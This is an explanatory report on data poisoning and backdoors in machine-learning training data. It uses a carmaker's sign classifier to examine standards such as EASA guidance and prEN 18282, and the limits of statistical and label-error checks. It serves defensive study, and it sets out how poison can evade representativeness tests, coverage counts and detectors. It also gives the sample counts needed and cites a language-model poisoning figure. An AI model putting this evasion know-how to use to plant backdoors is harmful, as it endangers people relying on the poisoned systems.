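Under prEN 18282, a provider identifies the circumstances in which the system operates, then its vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks, before selecting measures. Clause 10.1 has five parts, on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning. Clause 11.4 covers poisoning resistance testing, and another clause sets out the acceptance criteria.

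Some data-quality controls could count as detection measures under this scheme. CEN-CENELEC defines a detection measure as one meant to identify an attack or attempted attack, and mentions analysis of data characteristics as one possible basis for it, so outlier removal or label review might qualify. The carmaker would have to connect the check to a threat it had identified and show that it worked. If it ran the check only to improve average label accuracy, it would not have that evidence.

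CEN-CENELEC states in the draft's second principle that the document does not replace requirements outside cybersecurity, such as those on data governance. A provider therefore cannot substitute security work for checking whether the data are representative. Complying with the Act's data-governance requirements in Article 10 likewise does not satisfy its cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5), which are a separate obligation.

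CEN-CENELEC takes its definition of integrity, "property of accuracy and completeness", from the information security standard ISO/IEC 27000. Accuracy and completeness are also data-quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2, so a developer might mistakenly offer a label accuracy of 98% as evidence of integrity in the security sense. That figure measures how many labels are wrong, but not whether someone deliberately chose which ones.

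prEN 18282 does not cover conventional computer and network security, although this remains necessary. Protecting the supplier's server from intruders would fall under other standards. Most of those protections would not stop an authorised employee who delivers poisoned photographs through the normal channel. The draft's definition of a data poisoning attack includes that employee, since it covers any attacker who manipulates the data used to train a model.

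The CEN-CENELEC draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks either. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A provider who complied with every clause would have a reasoned and tested defence, but it could still fail against a new method of attack.

### Road vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) is the cybersecurity standard for cars. The introduction to ISO 21448, one of the two standards that ISO/PAS 8800 extends, lists ISO/SAE 21434 as the standard covering attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. This fits ISO/PAS 8800's focus on insufficiencies.

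The central method in ISO/SAE 21434 is a threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts list the assets that need protection and describe how someone might damage them. They rate the impact, trace attack paths and judge how feasible each path is. They combine the impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

A training set could be one of those assets, and the sticker attack would then be a threat scenario with an obvious impact. But the standard covers vehicle electronics in general and does not prescribe technical solutions. The carmaker's security team might list the camera, the brake controller and the internal network, but not the photographs that a supplier collected two years before the car existed. The safety team, applying the guideword "wrong" to a label, might note deliberate changes and leave them to the security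 team. The division between the standards works only if the two teams compare their lists.

### Which of these documents are final

Most of the texts that deal with machine learning and poisoning in detail are still drafts or non-binding guidance.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Data objectives, IS-01 to IS-03, ORG-02 | Published March 2024, not binding |
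| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Successor to Issue 02 | Proposed June 2026, comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | AI trustworthiness in aviation | Proposed November 2025 |
| Regulations 2022/1645 and 2023/203 | Information security in aviation organisations | Applicable |
| AI Act | Data governance in Article 10, poisoning in Article 15(5) | In force since August 2024, obligations apply in phases |
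| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Assurance of machine learning in aviation | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| EUROCAE report | Information security of AI in aviation | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 |
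| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Published 2021 |

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The article names Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration among the members of the group that helped write the notice. EASA still described the notice as a proposal in its September 2026 conference paper. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain.

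ED-324 will matter for the data-quality requirements because EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for DA-04 as industry standards progress. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, is writing it with the engineering association SAE, which numbers it ARP6983. Like the concept paper, the work programme in EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* treats security separately: ED-324 covers development and assurance, and another report assesses information security concerns. Supporting information and use cases for ED-324 are due in June 2027, so applicants may have the standard some months before worked examples.

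### Meeting only the data-quality requirements

Suppose the carmaker follows EASA's data objectives carefully but does none of the security work. Its supplier has added a faint pattern to 50 photographs without changing their labels. Reviewers agree with every label, each photograph counts towards the right cell of the operational design domain, and the checksums match those from the day of delivery. Unless the traceability requirement covers the supplier's editing, the dataset may satisfy every written requirement, and checking it more carefully against those requirements would not reveal the poisoning.

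Wrong labels do break the accuracy requirement, but developers normally allow some errors. If the carmaker accepts a label accuracy of 98%, it allows 1,000 wrong labels among 50,000. Jha, Hayase and Oh planted a backdoor by changing 1,000 labels in a training set of that size. The carmaker's data would also contain some accidental errors, so an attacker could change fewer than 1,000 labels without exceeding the limit. But the limit applies only to the number of errors, and an attacker can choose which labels to change.

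The carmaker could truthfully report that its data met the stated requirements, but not that it had assessed poisoning or chosen or tested a defence. Under EASA's approach, an applicant that cannot fully meet the learning-assurance objectives may add a safeguard, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system when the model's output looks wrong. EASA does not accept such a safeguard as compensation for incomplete work on information security. An applicant may therefore be able to use one to make up for gaps in its data-quality evidence, but not for skipping IS-01 to IS-03.

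Dividing the work between data and security specialists has advantages, since few people are expert in both. But the data team may check labels and coverage while the security team protects servers and access rights, and neither checks whether an authorised supplier has delivered poisoned data. To prevent this, whoever carries out IS-01 has to include the supplier and its annotators among the possible attackers.

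## What a coverage or representativeness statistic can register

Lightly poisoned data can meet every written requirement partly because a representativeness test compares proportions across a whole dataset. A small share of poisoned examples can change those proportions only slightly, whatever the examples contain.

### How far poison can move a proportion

Let P be the distribution of the honest photographs, Q the distribution of the poisoned ones and e the poison rate. The poisoned dataset then follows the mixture

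P′ = (1 − e)P + eQ.

For any event A, such as "the photograph shows a sign at night", the probability changes by

P′(A) − P(A) = e[Q(A) − P(A)].

Q(A) and P(A) both lie between 0 and 1, so the proportion cannot change by more than e in either direction. If 0.1% of the photographs are poisoned, no proportion changes by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The same limit applies to the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures, which *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) writes as

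D = sup |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap between two datasets in F(x), the share of values at or below x. Poisoning a fraction e of the data changes any such share by at most e, so it shifts D by at most e. For image brightness, the shift reaches e only if the poisoned photographs are all brighter than every honest one, or all darker. If every poisoned photograph has the median brightness of the honest ones, the shift is e/2.

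When the expected distribution is known, the test rejects the fit at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for the 100 samples in a worked example by StatsRef, an online statistics reference. Poisoning a fraction e of the samples shifts D by at most e, so even the largest possible shift reaches the threshold only at about 1.36√n poisoned samples.

| Samples in the dataset | Threshold for D | Poisoned samples needed to reach it | Poison rate |
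|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0061 | about 304 | 0.61% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00136 | 1,360 | 0.14% |
| 400,000,000 | 0.000068 | 27,200 | 0.0068% |

With more data, the test can detect a lower poison rate, but a larger number of poisoned samples can go undetected. The 4,000 poisoned images in 400 million mentioned earlier are well below the 27,200 in the table.

These figures describe the expected shift, but the measured shift also varies by chance. Clean random samples of 50,000 photographs have an average D of about 0.0039. With 50 poisoned photographs, the chance that the test rejects the dataset is at most about 15%, compared with 5% for clean data. When the number of poisoned photographs is closer to 304, random variation can determine whether the test rejects the dataset.

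The carmaker may also have to estimate the expected distribution from a reference sample. With 5,000 reference photographs, the threshold rises to about 0.020, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 poisoned photographs.

A chi-square test divides each squared difference by the expected count, so a difference of a given size counts for more in a rare category. If 10% of signs should appear at night and every poisoned photograph is a night scene, about 182 poisoned photographs would make the dataset fail the three-way lighting test described earlier. An attacker can avoid this by poisoning day, dusk and night photographs in the expected proportions.

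Accidental gaps in a dataset can also hide poisoned data. In the earlier example, where night photographs were scarce, adding 50 poisoned night photographs would lower the chi-square statistic from 589 to about 559, making the dataset look slightly more representative.

### Parameters that nobody listed

The mixture bound favors the test because it assumes that the poison changes the parameter being tested. The carmaker tests the parameters on its list, perhaps brightness, time of day and distance, but not whether a stop sign has a yellow sticker. If the listed parameters have the same distribution in the poisoned photographs as in the clean ones, that distribution stays the same at any poison rate.

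A sticker slightly changes an image's brightness. Suppose it covers 0.5% of the image and is 100 levels brighter than what it covers, on a scale of 0 to 255. Average brightness then rises by half a level. If brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 levels, putting the sticker on every photograph would shift D by about 0.005. The threshold for 50,000 photographs is 0.0061, so the expected shift is below it even at a poison rate of 100%. Poison that changes only the labels leaves the image parameters unchanged, so no test of those parameters can detect it.

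EASA wants applicants to set requirements before they choose a statistical technique, to avoid confirmation bias. This is sound advice, but a supplier who receives the requirements also learns which parameters to avoid changing if it wants to poison the data without being detected.

Poison can even change how often listed parameters occur together without changing the distribution of any one of them. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) prove this for two yes-or-no features in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. The attacker increases the share of samples with both features and the share with neither by ε each, and reduces the share with only the first and the share with only the second by ε each. The share with each feature stays the same, but the features occur together more often.

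In the largest version of their attack, Mohus and colleagues replaced 70,170 images, or 58% of a training set of celebrity faces, without changing how common high cheekbones or male faces were. In one image generator's output, the correlation between the two features rose from −0.135 to 0.440. With another pair of features, the effect became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. The attack biases a generator and does not plant a backdoor. The team expects it to work on classifiers too but did not test that.

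Comparing pairs of features would reveal the change. Mohus and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice, partly because the work grows with the square of the number of features. But a carmaker with 20 listed parameters would have only 190 pairs, which are easy to check. Their more serious objection is that the attacker can choose a feature that nobody has labelled. The carmaker would also need to know which associations are natural, and some of those may be stronger than the planted one.

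Evidence on testing several variables at once comes from research on drift, meaning accidental changes in data over time. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used five families of artificial data in which the relation between features and label changed but the features' own distributions did not. Most single-feature tests missed the change in four families, and in the fifth a fault in the data generator exposed it. Tests that compared features and label together detected the change in all five.

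The team then changed labels in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. When they changed 5.2% to 10.3% of the labels, the best test flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks of data and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When they changed only 0.29% to 0.57%, neither of the two best tests could reliably tell affected blocks from unaffected ones. Joint tests therefore help with hidden associations, but they too are unreliable when only a small amount of the data is poisoned.

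Pullu and colleagues also repeated an older benchmark on small images. When noise affected 10% of the images, a test of individual pixels typically needed 10,000 images to detect it. When 10% were rotated, shifted or zoomed, none of the three tests typically detected the change at any sample size tried. A faint trigger in 0.1% of the images would be much harder to detect.

### Counting samples per cell

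Coverage counts are meant to find cells with too few photographs, so adding poisoned photographs never makes a cell fail the minimum and can make it pass. For example, if the minimum is 50 and the cell for snow at night has only 20 clean photographs, 30 poisoned ones would bring the count to 50.

An upper limit on the number of photographs per cell would catch some additions. If a cell should contain 83 photographs, the average in the earlier example, its count would typically vary by about nine in either direction by chance, so 50 extra would stand out. But counts in clean data may differ between cells by much more than nine, and the developer may not know the right count for each cell. An attacker could also add just one photograph to each of 50 cells. An attacker who edits existing photographs, as in clean-label poisoning, doesn't change the counts.

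"Coverage" can also describe the network instead of the data, by measuring how many of the network's internal units a set of test inputs activates. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment with a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits. The experimenters replaced 1% to 10% of a 1,000-image test set with images carrying the backdoor's trigger. Five of the 14 coverage measures rose, while the others stayed almost constant or fell.

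Accuracy on the same test sets fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, which showed the problem more clearly than most of the coverage measures did. But both kinds of evidence required images with the trigger, which a developer who does not know the trigger would not have.

### An early experiment with two simple checks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried two of the simplest checks on a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In one attack, five poisoned samples made the network identify one particular face as somebody else. In another, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses blended so faintly into the training images that people would hardly notice them, and 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 90%. For a dataset of this size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold corresponds to about 1,050 poisoned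 samples, far more than either attack used.

The first check was to look for a person with suspiciously many images, because all the poisoned samples carried the same label. The average person had about 470 images, so 57 more would be an increase of 12%. But the clean dataset already had far more images of some people than of others, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the check was not effective. They did not measure a detection rate.

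They tested the second check by computing the average of all training images and removing the 5% farthest from it, about 30,000 images. This removed none of the poisoned samples in either attack, whereas deleting 5% at random would have removed one in twenty on average. A likely explanation is that a face with faint sunglasses is still close to an ordinary face, while an unusual background or lighting changes far more of the image. However, distance from a single average is a crude measure, so this result is weak evidence about outlier methods that use a neural network's feature space.

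*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which even a single poisoned sample is enough for these simple models. In a dataset of 50,000 samples, one sample changes any proportion by at most 0.002 percentage points. For language models, Mohus and colleagues cite a finding that roughly 250 poisoned documents can be enough regardless of the size of the training set. When the number needed stays fixed while the test's threshold grows with √n, collecting more data makes the attack harder for the test to detect.

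### When a statistic would help

A high poison rate makes poisoning easier to detect only if the poison also shifts something the developer measures. Suppose a trigger makes every poisoned photograph 20 levels brighter and leaves the spread of brightness at 40 levels. D would then be expected to shift by about a fifth of the poison rate, so reaching the threshold would take about 1,540 poisoned photographs, or 3% of the dataset.

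Testing each class separately makes detection more likely when the poison is concentrated in one class. For a class of 400 stop signs, the threshold corresponds to 27 poisoned photographs in the worst case. But if the carmaker tests 100 types of sign, it should expect about five false alarms. Correcting for this raises the threshold to about 41 photographs, still far below 304. The poison must still change the parameter being tested.

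A count by source can reveal more. If one photographer normally supplies 1% of the stop signs, about four of the 400, and then adds 50 poisoned ones, the photographer's share rises to 12%. The carmaker would notice this without knowing about the trigger, as long as the supplier honestly recorded who took each picture. An attacker with several accounts could spread the photographs among them.

These calculations don't rule out detecting poisoned samples by examining them one by one. The mixture bound limits how far proportions across the dataset can move, but it doesn't limit how unusual an individual sample can be. If no clean photograph contains a yellow square in a certain place, someone who knows to look for the square can detect the poisoning from a single photograph that has it.

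Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that a successful trigger attack must leave a detectable statistical difference. They prove that their purpose-built test can classify such attacks better than guessing. On images of German traffic signs, the test missed 1.2 percentage points more of the poisoned data than the best existing method, but its false-positive rate was 0.4 points lower.

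Their result is consistent with the mixture bound, because the test is designed to detect poisoning and the guarantee applies to a data source that was clean at some point. A carmaker that buys all its photographs from one unverified supplier may never have had a clean source. Esfandiari and colleagues also note that tracking drift, the most similar common practice, does not directly address poisoning, since many attacks leave a model's validation performance unchanged.

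## Why a planted trigger can look like a natural shortcut

A developer could search the data for any pattern that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task, instead of testing a list of known parameters. A backdoor trigger fits that description, but so do many accidental patterns, which researchers call shortcuts. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well in tests for the wrong reason.

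### Hospital markers and stickers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

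Much of the higher score probably came from recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

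Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, and varied only how they divided the cases between the two hospitals. With an even split, the AUROC was 0.739 on test data from the same hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on the same hospitals' data and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

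The metal token plays much the same role as the yellow square that predicted the label "speed limit" in *BadNets*. Even an accidental marker can work as a trigger. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the experimenters swapped the left/right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. A marker more common in positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of the disease more than swapping random patches of the same size did. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a feature that an attacker adds to the inputs to create a spurious correlation with the target label.

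### Why a detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. But owners who photograph their cats in hats could have produced a similar dataset innocently, and a detector that has only images and labels has no basis for treating the two datasets differently.

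An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which antlers made a model more likely to classify an image as a deer.

They sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes, and every assumption has a way to fail:

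- Some defences assume that poisoned samples lie apart from clean ones in a feature space. An adaptive attacker can design samples that do not.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain form, which a hat does not.
- A third group assumes that poisoned samples do nothing to improve accuracy on clean data, but some clean-label poison does.
- Some assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, so the model can do without any pattern found in only a few samples. Real datasets often contain rare features that the model needs.

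Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than a formal impossibility proof. Their argument is convincing for a detector that has only images and labels, but a carmaker's engineers also know that a yellow sticker does not turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, and they may know who supplied the photograph.

### Looking for the strongest feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues choose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they use the margin, which is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with some feature when exactly k training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is

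s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. A successful backdoor needs a low g without poison and a high g with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between.

Nobody knows in advance which images share the trigger, so the method estimates how every training image affects every other one:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.
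2. For each image z, fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin on z from the list of images in the training half. Its weight w(z, i) estimates how much image i raises or lowers that margin.
3. Search for a group of images that raise one another's margins much more than the other images do.
4. Give each image a score based on how often it ends up in such a group, delete the highest-scoring tenth and train a new model.

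For a group G of p images out of n, the estimated strength is the average over all z in G of

(mean of w(z, i) for i in G) − (mean of w(z, i) for i outside G).

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned set maximises this quantity if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size and the datamodels are accurate. Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so they start from a random group and swap images in and out as long as the quantity increases. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.

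They tested the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. In the "altered" clean-label setups, they also made the images harder to learn from, as Turner, Tsipras and Madry had done.

| Attack | Poison rate | AUROC of the score | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 0.94 | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 0.92 | 96.4% | 1.4% |
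| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 0.74 | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 0.80 | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 0.93 | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, altered | 5% | 0.93 | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 0.91 | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 0.96 | 50.6% | 3.4% |

The attack success rate fell below 4% in every setup. A competing method, ISPL, did slightly better in six of them but left rates of 9.9% and 26.1% in the other two.

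The method lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. At a poison rate of 1.5%, there are 750 poisoned images, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were unpoisoned. Since the method deletes a fixed share, it would also delete a tenth of a clean dataset.

It also takes a lot of computing. Each set of 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors because one network trained in about 40 seconds. If the carmaker's model took an hour to train on the same hardware, each set would take about 87 days.

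### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

The assumption failed in the second setup, which had 2,500 poisoned images. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, and adding one more no longer changed the model's output, presumably because the model had already learned the trigger. The measured strength was therefore close to zero. The AUROC of the strength estimate, calculated with the true poisoned set as the group, was 0.609, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven setups.

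Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by training on 30% of the data instead of half, which raised the AUROC to 0.993. They also deleted 20% of the images in this setup, because they knew it contained more poison. A carmaker wouldn't know the poison rate, so it would have to guess both percentages or try several.

A natural feature can also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. That is reasonable for a tennis ball in the background, but less so for a feature the model needs. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because each extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. On road-sign data, the method might pick out a rare sign and delete the few photographs of it.

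Weak triggers are also hard to detect. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that a low poison rate can create an effective backdoor but leave too weak a signal for detectors that examine the trained model. Ordinary features of each class also add to the score these detectors use. Khaddaj and colleagues tested no attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned images, so their results provide little evidence about an attack with 50.

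### Spare capacity in the model

A model can learn a trigger without getting worse at its task if it has capacity that the task leaves unused. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study this mathematically. A small example shows the idea. Let x₁ describe the shape of a sign, positive for speed-limit signs and negative for stop signs, and let x₂ be 1 if the sign has a yellow square and 0 otherwise. The classifier answers "speed limit" when

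x₁ + c·x₂ > 0.

Ordinary signs don't have the square, so x₂ is 0 for them and c doesn't affect how they are classified. If c is greater than 1, the classifier gives a poisoned stop sign (x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1) its false label, "speed limit". It then matches every training label, including the false ones, and still classifies every ordinary sign correctly.

Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still labeling ordinary data correctly. In their setting, this capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on the type of model and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poison rate can be close to zero. If the model has enough unused dimensions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker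 doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

They also describe a case in which training errors reveal the attack. If a linear classifier has to keep a wide margin between the classes and the trigger is small, it cannot fit enough poisoned samples without training errors. But the theory assumes that all the clean labels are correct. The carmaker's data contain accidental label errors, so a few training errors would not point to an attack.

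### Triggers that were already in the data

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that often appear beside other objects in ImageNet and Open Images, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. They then used one of these objects as the trigger and gave photographs containing it a false label. With 20% of the Open Images training data relabelled, the models gave the attacker's label to 68% of test images with the trigger, while accuracy on images without it fell from 79% to 72%.

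This attack changes only the labels, so a search for edited images would find nothing. A label review would easily expose it at this poison rate, because a fifth of the labels are wrong. Four backdoor detectors did worse. Removing the examples flagged by the most successful one lowered the attack's accuracy by only 4% on average.

A model can develop backdoors without anyone changing its training labels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

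Natural weaknesses in clean models may also cause false alarms. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, had several teams build detectors for backdoored models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), in nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams' detectors misclassified the same 4% to 14% of clean models. In one round, half of these models came from one of the 11 training datasets. The TrojAI team has not established whether that dataset contained shortcuts or the detectors handled an unfamiliar kind of data badly.

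### Trying each field's tools on the other's problem

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) finds only a few studies that treat backdoors as spurious correlations, and proposes that researchers in distribution shift and AI safety try each other's methods. Some of these methods already rely on similar ideas. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes shortcut detectors based on the assumption that a shortcut is easier to learn than the relevant features. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) says that backdoor defences often rely on training loss falling faster on poisoned samples.

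A backdoor detector has flagged an apparently accidental pattern in real data. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested outlier detectors on planted backdoors in models that match images with captions. They then ran one detector on CC3M, a web dataset of about three million captioned images that they had not poisoned, and inspected the top-ranked images by hand. Similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset.

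Huang and colleagues used optimisation to recover a trigger pattern from their own model and from a public one. The patterns had success rates of 92.4% and 98.9% when pasted onto ImageNet test images. Optimisation can sometimes find an effective pattern in a model that has no backdoor, so the rates alone do not prove that the cake pictures were the cause. But the repeated pictures were still a defect, and a search for duplicates might have found them too.

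Shortcut tools that need examples of the pattern are harder to use on backdoors. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches a separate set of probe images for features shared by images from different classes that the model assigns to the same class. If none of the carmaker's probe photographs shows a stickered sign, the tool has no example of the trigger.

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use one method to correct both planted triggers and natural shortcuts. The method edits the layer most responsible for the error. It can work with a single pair of images, one with the pattern and one without, but someone must already have found the pattern to make that pair.

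### Where the comparison breaks down

Yang and colleagues also point out that a trigger makes the model give the wrong answer, while a shortcut usually leads it to the right answer for the wrong reason. A shortcut therefore helps the model on ordinary inputs, and the model's accuracy drops when the shortcut is missing.

This makes testing on data from elsewhere a good check for shortcuts. New X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH would still have the hospital markings, so a model that relied on them would still do well, but the X-rays from Indiana exposed the shortcut. The same check would miss a planted trigger, because photographs from a second supplier would rarely include a stickered sign.

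An attacker can also choose a rarer pattern than chance is likely to produce. An accidental pattern normally has to occur often with the same label before a model learns it, and the hospital shortcut affected nearly every X-ray in the training set. An attacker can pick a sticker that appears on no ordinary sign and put it on 50 photographs. But rarity doesn't prove an attack, as the birthday cake example shows.

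Some simple checks for shortcuts are still worth doing. Following Zech and colleagues, the carmaker could try to predict each label from the supplier, camera and date, without using the image. If the predictions are accurate, the model may be learning the source instead of the sign. Like a count by source, this check can also reveal poison that comes mostly from one supplier.

When somebody notices a suspicious pattern, the carmaker can paste it onto other signs and compare its effect with that of random patches, as the COVID-19 experimenters did. This test works whether the pattern is accidental or planted, and in both cases the first repair is to remove or correct the affected photographs and train again. But if the data team records the stickers as one more shortcut and deletes the 50 photographs, the security team may never learn that it should examine everything else the supplier delivered.

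## Experiments with label-error detection and noise-robust training

Experts who relabel 1,000 of 50,000 photographs leave the other 49,000 unchecked, so developers also use software that scores every label. The software flags labels that look unlikely given the other samples and their labels. This works well for scattered mistakes, but an attacker who changes many labels also changes the data the software uses to judge each label.

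### How the tools find a wrong label

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from a model's predictions on images it did not train on. The developer splits the data into four parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. Let p(j | x) be the predicted probability that image x belongs to class j. Each class gets its own threshold:

t(j) = average of p(j | x) over all images labelled j.

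If an image has the label i but p(j | x) reaches t(j), the method counts it as an image of class j with the label i. If the image reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method picks the class with the highest probability. For example, the threshold might be 0.9 for 60 km/h signs and 0.7 for 80 km/h signs, because the model is less sure of photographs labelled 80. A photograph labelled 60 with a probability of 0.75 for 80 then counts as a mislabelled 80 sign.

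The counts C(i, j) give an estimate of the joint distribution of given and true labels, which is the share of the dataset that has label i and truly belongs to class j:

Q(i, j) = [C(i, j) / Σⱼ C(i, j)] × n(i) / n.

Here n(i) is the number of photographs labelled i, and n is the size of the dataset. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled 60, and the method counts 760 of them as 60 signs and 40 as 80 signs. The other 200 reach no threshold. The estimate is then 40/800 of 1,000, or 50 mislabelled photographs, which is 0.1% of the carmaker's 50,000.

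Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on an image's true class, not on the image itself. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if three more conditions hold. Images of a class must be more likely than images of any other class to receive that class's label, errors in the predicted probabilities must stay within certain limits, and no image's predicted probabilities may reach the thresholds for more than one class.

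When 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were randomly changed and the errors were spread over all pairs of classes, the method found 86% of the errors with a precision of 67%. On ImageNet, where nobody had planted errors, people checked 500 flagged images and found that 58% had a wrong label, showed more than one object or belonged to overlapping classes.

A simpler tool compares each image with its nearest neighbours in a feature space:

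d(x) = share of the k nearest neighbours whose label differs from the label of x.

Comparing an image's label with those of its neighbours assumes that nearby images belong to the same class and that most of them have correct labels. A prototype audit instead compares each image with the average position of each class, and treats the image as suspicious if it is more similar to another class's average than to its own class's. Wrong labels shift these averages, so the method assumes that there are too few of them to matter much.

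Other tools use the loss, which is −log p(label | x) for the usual loss function. They are based on the assumption that a network learns the patterns shared by many samples before it memorises individual wrong labels, so that a high loss indicates an error. Noise-robust training applies the same idea while the model learns. Co-Teaching, for instance, trains two networks together, and each selects low-loss samples for the other to learn from. MentorNet uses a training schedule meant to avoid mislabelled samples. In the test with 20% random errors, Northcutt and colleagues measured accuracies of 78.4% for ordinary training, 81.2% for Co-Teaching, 84.9% for MentorNet and 91.1% after cleaning with confident learning.

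### Labels chosen to work together

FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, violates these assumptions because it chooses labels for their combined effect on training. It searches for label changes that make training on clean images resemble training on conventionally backdoored ones. On CIFAR-10, changing 500 labels (1%) gave an attack success rate of 87.2%, and changing 150 gave 12.4%. Two simpler ways of choosing the labels needed about ten times as many changes. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact model, but the attack works better when the attacker knows more of the training data. With 1,500 changes, success was 74.1% when the attacker knew 40% of the training set and 21.8% when it knew 20%.

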